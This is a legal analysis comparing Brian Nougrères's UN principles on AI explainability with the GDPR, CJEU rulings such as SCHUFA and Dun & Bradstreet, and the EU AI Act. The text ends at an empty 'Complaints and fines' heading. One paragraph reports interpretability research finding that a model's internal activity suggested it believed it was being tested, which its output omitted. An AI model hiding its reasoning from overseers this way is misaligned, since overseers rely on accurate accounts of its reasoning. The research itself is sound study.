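# Ana Brian Nougrères's AI transparency and explainability principles compared with European data protection and AI law

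## What do Brian Nougrères's principles require?

Ana Brian Nougrères is a Uruguayan law professor and the United Nations Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy. A Special Rapporteur is an independent expert appointed by the UN Human Rights Council to report and advise on one subject, and cannot bind states. She took up the post on 1 August 2021, according to the Council of Europe's *Ana Brian Nougrères to meet the Committee of Convention 108* (2021). She still held it in March 2026, when she presented a report on the cross-border collection of personal data, according to CADE's *UN privacy expert warns of legal gaps in global collection* (2026).

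In 2023 Brian Nougrères argued before the UN General Assembly that people deserve an explanation when someone uses artificial intelligence to make a decision about them. A year later she included this requirement in draft legal text. Four European instruments address some of the same issues. The European Union has the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main data protection law, and the AI Act. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has two treaties, Convention 108+ (a 1981 data protection treaty that a 2018 protocol modernised) and the 2024 AI Convention.

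Her reports use the vocabulary of data protection law. The data subject is the person the data is about. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, such as a bank that scores loan applicants, and a processor handles data on the controller's behalf. A solely automated decision is one made by automated processing without meaningful human involvement. Transparency means telling people that an organisation processes their data or uses AI, why it does so, and what the consequences are. Explainability means being able to give a person understandable reasons for a decision about them. A bank that states on its application form that software scores applicants has been transparent, but according to Brian Nougrères it must also explain its decision to an applicant it turns down.

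### From notice to reasons

Brian Nougrères started with notice, meaning what a data controller must tell people. *Principles underpinning privacy and the protection of personal data* (Brian Nougrères, 2022) tabulated these duties in seven international texts: the GDPR, Convention 108+, the UN's 1990 guidelines on computerised data files, and standards from the OECD, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, the Organization of American States and the Ibero-American Data Protection Network. The UN guidelines had no transparency principle. The other six texts required controllers to identify themselves and state their purpose, and five of those six also required them to name the recipients of the data and the rights of the data subject.

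In her table, only the GDPR obliged controllers to disclose automated decision-making and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", meaning how an automated system reaches its decision. She called this duty "particularly noteworthy". The table covers duties of notice, so it leaves out Article 9 of Convention 108+, which lets a person ask for the reasoning behind processing. She took the GDPR duty to mean that people should understand how a controller *will* process their information, including whether AI is involved. This is a description of a system, which a controller could write before making a decision about anyone.

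The following year, in *Principles of transparency and explainability in the processing of personal data*, Brian Nougrères (2023) treated explainability as a separate principle covering the reasons for individual decisions. She argued that people need to know which data and what logic produced a decision so that they can tell whether it is correct and defend themselves if it is not. Due process requires this information, in her view, because it serves as evidence of error or injustice. For example, a claimant who loses a benefit because a database holds the wrong income cannot contest the decision until she learns that the agency considered her income and what figure it used.

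This ground has two implications, whether or not she intended them. First, an explanation's content is good enough if the person could use it to build an objection. Second, it matters little whether the decision is fully automated, since the claimant is just as helpless when a clerk signs off on the software's recommendation. The wording of her conclusion fits this second point, because it covers decisions "made on the basis of" AI, not only those AI makes alone.

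Brian Nougrères compiled much of her 2023 report from other sources. The pages on transparency in AI consist largely of quotations from the European Commission, UNESCO, the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, the Spanish data protection agency and the Ibero-American network. For explainability, she summarised four principles from the US standards institute NIST: a system should give reasons, its audience should be able to understand them, they should be accurate, and the system's limits should be clear. The phrase about explanations that "accurately reflect the system's reasoning" comes from an article by Ignacio Gavilán. The idea of an accountable human to whom people can take their concerns comes from a 2020 resolution of the Global Privacy Assembly, a forum of data protection authorities. Even her central conclusion, that people deserve a "clear, simple, complete, truthful and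 understandable explanation", closely follows a passage by the legal scholar Nelson Remolina Angarita that she had quoted one page earlier.

Her additions include the link to the right to a defence. The expert group had already observed that without an explanation a decision "cannot be duly contested", and she turned this observation into a legal claim. Her conclusions also omit the group's qualifications. The group wanted decisions to be explainable "to the extent possible", said the need for explanation depended on the context and the severity of a mistake, and warned that a more explainable system may be less accurate.

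Brian Nougrères's four recommendations are milder than the conclusions, and only one calls for legislation. She urged states to promote transparency in AI, write explainability into their laws, promote ethical practices, and support digital literacy so that citizens can demand respect for their rights.

Some existing laws already went part of the way toward her principles. Ecuador's data protection act of 2021 lets people demand a reasoned explanation of a decision based "solely or partially" on automated assessments, if it has legal effects on them or violates their fundamental rights. They can also obtain the assessment criteria, ask what data was used and where it came from, and contest the result. The word "partially" matters because it covers decisions that a clerk makes with an automated recommendation. In Uruguay, people affected by an automated evaluation can ask for the criteria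 and for information on the program. Colombia's rule is narrower and does not depend on whether AI was used. A lender that rejects an application must, on request, give the objective reasons in writing.

### The wording of the 2024 draft

Brian Nougrères's *Proposal for the updating of General Assembly resolution 45/95* (2024) would replace the General Assembly's non-binding 1990 guidelines. Three of the draft's 24 principles deal with explanation, and they differ in scope.

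| Principle | Decisions covered | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|
| 11, automated individual decisions | Solely automated evaluations of a person that have legal or significant effects | A right not to be subject to them, unless a contract, domestic law or consent allows it. In contract and consent cases, also human intervention, an explanation, and the chance to comment and to challenge |
| 12, transparency | Automated decisions, profiling, and decision processes involving AI "or other technologies" | Without having to ask: the technology, the data, the basic reasoning, whether a qualified human checked the decision, and its possible effects |
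| 13, explainability | Any "decision affecting the data subject" | On request: a truthful, complete and case-specific explanation of the data and the process, and an accountable human to turn to |

Principle 11 gives people the least protection when the state makes automated decisions about them. The right to avoid an automated decision does not apply where domestic law authorises the decision, and the listed safeguards cover only decisions based on contract or consent. Under this principle, a bank that refused a loan by algorithm would owe an explanation, but a welfare agency that stopped a payment by algorithm under a statute would not. Article 22 of the GDPR has the same three exceptions but requires the authorising law to contain safeguards.

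Principle 13 closes the gap if read literally. Its first sentence mentions neither AI nor automation, sets no threshold of seriousness and does not distinguish between contract and statute, so it would cover a decision an official made using a spreadsheet, or an online shop's choice of which discount to offer. The later sentences refer to "the system used" and to "automated decisions", so Brian Nougrères probably had machines in mind throughout. On either reading, the principle covers partly automated decisions, because a system that only advises an official is still used to make the decision.

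Principle 13 seems better read widely, as giving everyone what principle 11 reserves for contract and consent, because under principle 18 the interpretation most favourable to the data subject prevails in case of doubt. A government might object that this reading makes the restriction in principle 11 pointless. But principle 11 would still have an effect, because it expressly provides for human intervention and the right to challenge.

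Principle 12 is less clear about timing. It first requires controllers to give notice before or at the moment of collection, then lists what they must tell people about automated and AI-assisted decisions without saying when. A controller cannot give the reasoning behind a decision, or report that a human has checked it, before making the decision. So either the duty continues after the decision, and people would get reasons without having to ask, or "reasoning" here means a general description of the method. Principle 18 again supports the more generous reading, in this case the first.

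The duty to explain falls on the controller or the processor. This is narrower in one respect than the 2023 conclusions, in which Brian Nougrères called on the *developers* of AI to be transparent about how their systems reach decisions. A company that builds a scoring model, sells it to a bank and never handles an applicant's data is neither controller nor processor for that applicant. The bank would have to explain a model it did not build, and the draft gives it no express right to the developer's help. The accountable human must be able to receive concerns and trigger a review, but Principle 13 does not require that he or she be able to reverse the decision.

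### Trade secrets and security

The draft does not expressly let a controller withhold an explanation because it would reveal a trade secret or a security method. Principle 6 permits departures for national security, public order, public health, morality and the rights of others, provided a law spells out the limits and safeguards. But it permits them only from principles 1 to 4 and, more narrowly, from principle 5 on discrimination. On the text alone, a police force whose software flagged a traveller would have to give that traveller a complete account on request.

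This looks more like an oversight than a decision by Brian Nougrères to make explanation absolute. The exceptions clause repeats, almost word for word, one in the United Nations' *Guidelines for the Regulation of Computerized Personal Data Files* (1989), which the General Assembly adopted in final form in 1990. Of the ten principles in that older text, the five before the clause contained nearly all the individual guarantees, and those after it covered data security, supervision, cross-border transfers and scope. The 2024 draft placed its new individual rights after the clause but did not change the principle numbers cited in it.

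A state that wanted an exception would have to argue for one. It could say that the draft leaves implementation procedures to each state, or that an explanation is a form of access to one's data under principle 4, where "the rights and freedoms of others" might protect a company's secrets. Principle 18 weakens both arguments. A more promising argument for companies is that the reasons for a decision seldom include source code, so an honest explanation need not reveal much. This helps a lender but does very little for a fraud investigator, who needs to keep the reasons themselves secret. Any legislature that adopted the text would probably add an exception for such cases.

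### Can the explanations be truthful?

Some AI systems may be impossible to explain. In her 2023 report, Brian Nougrères quoted Gavilán's warning of "profound technical difficulties", then Remolina Angarita's view that the challenge is not minor but "is achievable if there is a willingness" to explain. She did not reconcile the two. The question became more pressing in 2024, because principle 13 requires explanations that "accurately reflect the reasoning of the system", which a plausible but wrong explanation would not do.

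Developers may be willing to explain their AI systems but not understand them well enough to do so. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that developers do not understand how their own systems work. Anthropic has spent years trying to change that, and Amodei thought recent breakthroughs had put it on the right track.

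*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several common methods for explaining AI systems can yield plausible explanations of neural networks whose internal settings are random. Such networks have learned nothing, so they have no reasoning to explain. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and obtained apparent signs of social emotion from the standard analysis. One of the methods is feature attribution, which scores each input by its contribution to the output. A lender might use this kind of tool to tell an applicant that her debts counted against her. Such an explanation may be true, but its plausibility is not evidence that it is. Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to test each explanation against rival hypotheses and to state how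 uncertain it is.

One can ask a large language model for its reasons, but the answer may leave things out. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one module to translate a model's internal activity into text and another to reconstruct the activity from that text alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the text must carry. Applied to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases in which the model's internal activity suggested a belief that it was being tested, but its output did not mention this. This is progress towards identifying a model's actual reasons, but the training rewards reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithfulness. The researchers therefore checked their case studies by independent methods, which a bank could hardly do for every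 applicant.

The leading laboratories have meanwhile adopted more modest goals. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported on 3 December that Anthropic's team, which had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, now gives priority to work that can help safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason was a concern that more of a model's thinking goes on without appearing in its written reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had similarly moved away a year earlier from what Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, called "ambitious reverse-engineering". These choices about where to spend effort do not prove that full explanation is impossible. Cammarata, a well-informed optimist, maintains in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions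 of parameters. He offers this as a working hypothesis, and even if he is right, understanding neurons is still far from explaining why Ms Pérez did not get the flat.

Defenders of the principles can reasonably reply that giving reasons for a decision is different from fully describing the mechanism behind it. Judges, for example, give reasons without describing how their brains work. The sources that Brian Nougrères compiled support this view. The Ibero-American network asked for the basic operation of the model and the weight of the data, but thought a complete explanation of the algorithm unnecessary. The Spanish agency warned that technical detail may confuse people, and suggested telling them instead how old the data were, how much each item counted, how often the system makes mistakes and whether a qualified human supervised it.

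How much the reply can explain depends on the system. Suppose a lender adds up points for income, debts and years at an address, and requires 600. The lender can give a short, complete and accurate explanation to an applicant who lost 40 points for her debts and scored 570. With a large neural network, the lender can still rerun the application with lower debts and report whether the answer changes. That report truthfully describes how the system behaves, and the applicant can use it to object, which is what due process needs. But it may not accurately describe the system's reasoning, and it is incomplete because other changes might also have altered the result.

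So Remolina Angarita's claim holds for simple systems, and it holds for complex ones if "reasons" means tested statements about what would have changed the outcome. The stricter reading fits the words of principle 13 more naturally. On that reading, a controller that lets a large language model decide about people cannot currently be sure of complying, however willing it is. A willing controller would have to choose a system it can explain, so principle 13 would also limit which systems may make decisions about people.

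## Does the GDPR already give people an explanation of an automated decision?

The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, lets a person demand an explanation when an automated system alone makes a decision with serious effects on them. Its articles on automated decisions don't use the word "explanation", and scholars argued for years over whether the right existed. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, settled the main point in February 2025 by confirming that it does.

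### What the text provides

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Article 22(2) allows these decisions only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them and lays down safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented.

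In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The article doesn't list an explanation, which appears only in Recital 71. That recital says that people should be able "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

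Three other provisions require controllers to give people information. Article 13(2)(f) applies when a controller collects data from the person, Article 14(2)(g) when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15(1)(h) when the person asks for access to their data. All three use the same words to require the controller to disclose any automated decision-making "referred to in Article 22(1) and (4)" and, "at least in those cases", to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing for the person.

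These duties also cover decisions that a statute authorises. If a welfare agency uses an algorithm to stop a payment, it must therefore answer a claimant who asks about the algorithm's logic. Principle 11 of Brian Nougrères's 2024 draft would not require this. Article 23 lets legislatures restrict the duties when necessary and proportionate, for example to detect crime or protect the rights of others, so they can make an exception for fraud investigators. The draft has no such exception.

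### The argument over a "right to explanation"

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman started the debate with *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, first circulated in 2016. They thought the GDPR would in effect let people ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. In their view, an adequate explanation would at least show how the inputs related to the prediction, including which ones counted most.

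Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017). They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and why it reached a particular decision. A lender can describe its general criteria at any time, but it can give the reasons for refusing Ms Pérez only after refusing her. Articles 13 and 14 require notice around the time the controller obtains the data, which is normally before any decision, so that notice can only cover the system in general. A person can make a request under Article 15 later, but that article repeats the wording of the other two, including the forward-looking phrase "envisaged consequences". Wachter and her co-authors concluded that Article 15 required no more explanation than Articles 13 and 14.

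They also relied on the drafting history. The European Parliament had wanted to include an explanation among the binding safeguards, but the final text left it in the recital. In their view, the GDPR gave people only a limited right to be informed. They did not object to explanations, and recommended adding the missing right to Article 22(3).

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that the binding articles already contained the right, regardless of the recital's status. Information is "meaningful" if it is useful to the person who receives it, and they thought it should at least enable her to exercise her rights. They also doubted that explaining the system could be clearly separated from explaining the decision. An applicant who knows her own debts and how many points a lender deducts for each can work out why the lender rejected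 her.

That reply works well for a points system, but less well if the lender describes its system only vaguely, as one that "considers income and payment history". Much of the dispute was therefore about how specific the information about the "logic" must be, which the text did not define.

### When a credit score is a decision

The CJEU had to decide who owed an explanation before deciding what it must contain. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

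The data protection authority rejected OQ's complaint, and she went to court in Wiesbaden. The court saw that she might not be able to get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The CJEU (2023) closed this gap by holding that "decision" is a broad term that can include calculating a score. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient, so the score significantly affected the applicant. The agency that produces a score is therefore making an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU also read Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

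The Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023). If a bank's loan officers often approve applicants with poor scores after looking at other evidence, the score is probably not a decision under this ruling.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading case on what people must be told is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer known as CK a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, that CK was not creditworthy enough.

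CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. The agency appealed, citing a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that suggested very good credit, but neither explained why she had failed the credit check. When CK tried to have the judgment enforced, the City of Vienna refused, saying the agency had already done enough, although the agency had provided nothing new.

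CK then went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert. The expert thought the agency should disclose the data it had used about her, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the agency should also supply a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required all of this.

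The CJEU began with the purpose of the right, noting that people cannot effectively contest an automated decision, or comment on it, unless they understand the reasons for it. This is essentially the due process argument that Brian Nougrères had made in 2023. The Court concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result it produced. On this point Selbst and Powles were right and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were wrong, although the Court used Recital 71 only to interpret a binding article and did not treat the recital itself as binding.

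The explanation must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, so that she can understand which of her data the system used. The controller has this duty even if the system is complicated. The Court suggested that the national court could accept information on how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. In a case like CK's, the agency might say that her frequent changes of address counted against her, and that she would have passed if she had lived at her current address for another year.

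The GDPR requires a concise and intelligible explanation. Neither the algorithm, which most customers could not use, nor a detailed description of every step would meet that requirement. The Court therefore did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum, but it did require the agency to explain why the score it had sent CK differed from the assessment on which the operator acted. CK could also obtain that assessment, because it was personal data about her.

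CK can check whether the agency has her address right, but she still cannot easily check whether its account of the calculation is true, a difficulty that had worried the Vienna court. The expert's list would have helped her. Without it, she depends largely on the supervisory authority, the independent public body that enforces data protection law. The authority can demand all the information it needs from the controller.

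The ruling on trade secrets makes such checks more likely. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, where it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this, because the authority or court must weigh the interests case by case.

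This is a reasonable compromise for companies, since they can show their formula to a regulator without giving it to competitors. But the process may be slow for customers. More than five years passed between the first Austrian judgment in CK's favour and the ruling from Luxembourg, and the case then had to return to Vienna.

### How this compares with Brian Nougrères's standard

Brian Nougrères published her report on explainability before either judgment. She described the measures she had collected as "partially aligned" with the GDPR. She quoted Articles 14(2)(g) and 15(1)(h) but did not say where the measures differed from the GDPR, and those differences are now smaller than when she wrote.

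Brian Nougrères wanted explanations to be "clear, simple, complete, truthful and understandable". The Court's requirement that they be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible covers most of this. Its phrase "actually applied" covers truthfulness, because a plausible account of a different calculation would not comply.

The GDPR less clearly meets Brian Nougrères's call for a complete explanation. The Vienna court had asked, in essence, whether a person can demand an exhaustive explanation, and the CJEU answered that the controller must provide "relevant information". But Brian Nougrères also cited advice that a full account of the algorithm is unnecessary. By "complete" she probably meant that the controller should give every reason that mattered, which would make the difference small.

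The difference between the GDPR and the 2024 draft could be larger for complex systems. The Court indicated that telling people what would have changed the outcome may be enough under the GDPR, but this would not satisfy a strict reading of the draft's principle 13. Even under the GDPR, a lender that uses a neural network cannot be entirely sure that such an explanation is enough, because it must still describe the principles its system actually applied.

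The main difference is in scope. Suppose a benefits officer receives an automated recommendation to stop a payment, reads the file, and sometimes overrules the software. If the officer's review is genuine, the decision is not solely automated, and Article 15(1)(h) does not guarantee the claimant an explanation. The words "at least in those cases" allow controllers to explain more but do not require them to. The claimant can still obtain the data about her, probably including the recommendation, so she may learn that the software marked her as a risk but not why. Brian Nougrères would give her the reasons as well. Article 86 of the EU AI Act addresses part of this gap.

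The GDPR right also does not cover trivial decisions, which principle 13 would cover. Principle 11 stays within the GDPR's limits. Neither the GDPR right nor the draft covers developers that never handle the person's data, but Dun & Bradstreet could not rely on this exclusion because it had scored CK itself.

### Do companies comply?

Regulators have fined companies for failing to explain automated refusals. In May 2023 Berlin's data protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000 over an automated rejection of a credit card application. When the applicant, who had a good credit score and a high regular income, asked why the bank had turned him down, it gave him only general information about its scoring method. In September 2025 Hamburg's commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 in a similar case involving several customers with good credit. The Berlin fine came before both CJEU judgments,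 so at least one authority was already demanding individual reasons while scholars were still debating whether the GDPR required them.

Courts have also questioned claims that a human made the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions. The court was not persuaded that this review was much more than symbolic, and ordered Uber to explain the decisions. A controller therefore cannot avoid the duty to explain by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

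There is less evidence about ordinary requests that never reach a regulator. For *Explaining Automated Decision-Making* (2022), Jacob Dexe, Ulrik Franke and colleagues recruited insurance customers to ask 26 companies in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden how they set premiums. Many of the answers had shortcomings or omissions. One possible reason was that the GDPR's language versions differ. The CJEU later noted that the Dutch word for "meaningful" suggests usefulness, while the Romanian one suggests relevance. It decided that these meanings complement one another, which should leave companies less room to choose the least demanding. The insurance study predates that ruling and covers pricing in only one industry, so it cannot show how companies answer now.

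### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, opposes the changes. Its *Analysis of the proposed changes to the GDPR, article by article* (2026) shows the proposed wording beside the current text.

The Commission would replace the right not to be subject to an automated decision with a statement that such decisions are allowed "only where" one of the exceptions applies. It would also let a controller treat automation as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". At present, a customer can argue that a bank with plenty of loan officers does not need to let software decide alone, but that argument would fail under the proposal.

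EDRi (2026) objected that this would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The change in form seems less serious than the objection suggests, because "only where" still rules out every other case, much as the CJEU's reading does. The change to the contract exception matters more, because it would make more automated decisions lawful. People would still have a right to an explanation of those decisions, since the Commission did not propose to delete Article 15(1)(h).

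Another amendment could make that right harder to use. Controllers can already refuse "manifestly unfounded or excessive" requests, or charge for them. The Commission would let them do the same when people abuse the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". It would also lower the burden of proof, so that a controller would need only reasonable grounds to believe a request was excessive. Someone like CK would have a good argument against a refusal, because the CJEU has held that the main purpose of Article 15(1)(h) is to help people contest automated decisions. Workers who want evidence for an employment dispute may be in a weaker position. Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, reported that Uber drivers had used access requests to defend their employment rights, and that a European Trade Union Institute study found the proposal would weaken workers' data protection.

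The proposed exemptions from notice would affect automated decisions less. Controllers whose activities are not data-intensive could skip some notices if people probably already know the information, but controllers that make automated decisions under Article 22(1) could not.

Member states have resisted the rewrite of Article 22. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early compromise in the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, that appeared to drop the new structure. A second compromise in April kept the prohibition and the individual right, according to the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). But it moved much of the Commission's change to the contract exception into a recital, which says that automation need not be the only possible way to make the decision. A bank could still cite that recital in court. The second compromise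 also kept the idea of refusing abusive requests.

EU ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that Parliament had not yet adopted its own position and that its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Negotiations on a final text cannot start until Parliament adopts its position. The existing Article 22 and the CJEU's interpretation of Article 15 continue to apply until the two institutions agree.

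## What does the EU AI Act add?

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation even when a human made the final decision about them. It covers cases that the GDPR misses, such as when a manager rejects a job applicant partly because software ranked her low. But the right applies only to certain uses of AI, and people probably cannot rely on it before December 2027.

The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, works much like product safety law and reserves its heaviest duties for high-risk AI systems. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. An employer that buys recruitment software is a deployer. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and postponed much of it. This regulation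 is separate from the proposed GDPR amendments.

### Who can demand an explanation?

*Article 86*, as currently worded on the AI Act Service Desk, lets a person demand an explanation from a deployer that made a decision about them based on a high-risk system's output.

The system must be on the list of high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the listed fields include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The last field includes assessing people's creditworthiness and eligibility for public benefits. Article 86 excludes one listed field, critical infrastructure.

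Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not classed as high-risk if its provider concludes that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that assessment, and authorities can ask to see it. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, so a company whose software scores job candidates cannot use it.

The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, the same threshold as in the GDPR. The person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. This part of the test depends on the person's own view, so a deployer cannot refuse just because it thinks the decision was harmless, though it can still argue that the effect was too slight.

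If these conditions are met, the deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Article 86(2) allows exceptions under EU or national law, so legislatures can protect police and fraud investigations.

Under Article 86(3), the AI Act's right to an explanation applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. Someone whom the GDPR entitles to an explanation of a solely automated decision must therefore rely on the GDPR.

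### The refused phone customer

A phone company refused CK a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. She would probably gain nothing from Article 86. Creditworthiness assessments are on the Act's high-risk list, and recital 58 mentions telecommunications among the services to which they can block access. But the Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and a fixed formula written by people may not qualify. Even if the credit agency's system did qualify, the CJEU has held that the GDPR already entitles CK to an explanation, so under Article 86(3) she would have to rely on the GDPR instead.

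Suppose instead that an employee of the phone company had genuinely reviewed the agency's score before refusing her. The score would be less likely to count as a solely automated decision, and CK might lose her GDPR right. Article 86 might not help her either, because it covers only decisions "taken by the deployer". If the agency runs the system and sells the scores, the phone company makes the decision without using the system itself.

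The CJEU closed a similar gap in the SCHUFA case by reading "decision" broadly. A court could close this one by treating a company that regularly buys scores as a user of the system that produces them. The Act's definition of a deployer, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, requires only that the organisation use the system "under its authority". It is debatable whether buying a score counts as such use.

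### The rejected job applicant

Suppose software ranks 60 applicants for a job. A manager reads every application, sometimes departs from the ranking, and rejects a woman the software ranked 41st. Because the manager's review is genuine, the GDPR does not guarantee her the reasons for her rejection.

Article 86 should cover her. Recruitment is on the list, the software profiles candidates, and the employer is the deployer. Losing a job opportunity is a significant effect, and she could reasonably consider that the decision harmed her right to equal treatment.

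The employer's best defence would be that the ranking did not influence the decision enough. The article covers decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output, but recital 171, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, refers to decisions "based mainly upon" it. If the recital's wording prevailed, an employer could avoid the duty by showing that the ranking was one factor among several. The article's broader wording seems the better guide because it is binding. It also requires the deployer to explain the system's role, which would be less useful if the system always had the main role.

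It is less clear how much the employer must tell her about the ranking itself. The employer might say that the software compared her CV with those of successful employees, that the manager took the result into account, and that she lacked management experience. This would describe the system's role but not explain why she came 41st, which may be because the software marked her down for a two-year career break.

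Recital 171 supports a fuller answer, since it calls for an explanation that people can use to exercise their rights. She cannot object to the treatment of her career break unless she knows that it counted against her. If the ranking influenced the manager, the main reasons for her rank should therefore count as "main elements" of the decision. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) similarly calls for a broad interpretation of "explanation" in credit scoring and finds existing methods of generating explanations inadequate.

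### Notices, instructions and labels

Articles 13, 26(11) and 50 also require transparency, but none of them entitles a person to the reasons for a decision.

| Provision | Who must inform whom | What they must disclose | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider informs deployer | How to interpret and use a high-risk system, and its limits | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26(11) | Deployer informs the person | That a listed high-risk system is making or assisting decisions about them | 2 December 2027 |
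| Article 50 | Provider or deployer informs the public | That they are dealing with an AI system or with certain AI-made content | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86 | Deployer informs a person who asks | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on paper |

Brian Nougrères's draft leaves open how a bank should meet its duty to explain a model it did not build. Article 13 addresses this problem by requiring the provider to give deployers instructions that help them interpret the system's output and, where applicable, information that helps explain it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that providers present each output with an explanation and a concise account of that explanation's limitations. A deployer could use this explanation card when someone asks for reasons under Article 86.

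The notice described in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* matters because applicants who do not know that an employer uses ranking software have little reason to ask about it. The duty to give notice also covers systems that only assist a human. Recital 93, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, adds that deployers should tell people about their right to an explanation. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, but an outside applicant would depend on the general notice.

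Article 50 requires organisations to disclose their use of AI, which is a limited form of transparency in Brian Nougrères's terms. A bank's chatbot must make clear that it is an AI system unless this is obvious, but the article does not require the bank to explain why it refused a loan. The other duties cover marking AI-generated content, labelling deepfakes and certain texts, and telling people when an organisation uses emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the article does not require an organisation to disclose why it uses emotion recognition.

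### What applies today?

Article 50 has applied in full since 2 December 2026, when the grace period for providers of older systems that generate content ended. The EU postponed Articles 13 and 26 by 16 months for systems listed in Annex III because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The postponement covers three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on its face it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the amendment also postponed the rule in Article 6 that makes systems listed in Annex III high-risk. A deployer could argue that no listed system is legally "high-risk" until December 2027, so Article 86 doesn't cover any of them before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 identifies the systems it covers by referring to Annex III, and that an employer can explain why it rejected her without a technical standard.

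Article 111(2) would be a bigger obstacle for her. When a high-risk system was on the market before the relevant Chapter III date, the amended Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. For listed systems the date is 2 December 2027, so every listed system now in use was on the market before then. An employer could therefore probably refuse a request under Article 86 today.

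This rule could weaken Article 86 well beyond 2027. Recital 39 of the amending regulation extends the exemption to later copies of the same type and model. If a ranking tool first went on sale in 2026 and its design had not changed significantly, an employer could buy it in 2029 and owe applicants no explanation under the Act. Recruitment software changes often, but routine updates may not count as significant. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits claimant may therefore eventually have a firmer right to an explanation than someone applying for a job at a private company.

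### Complaints and fines

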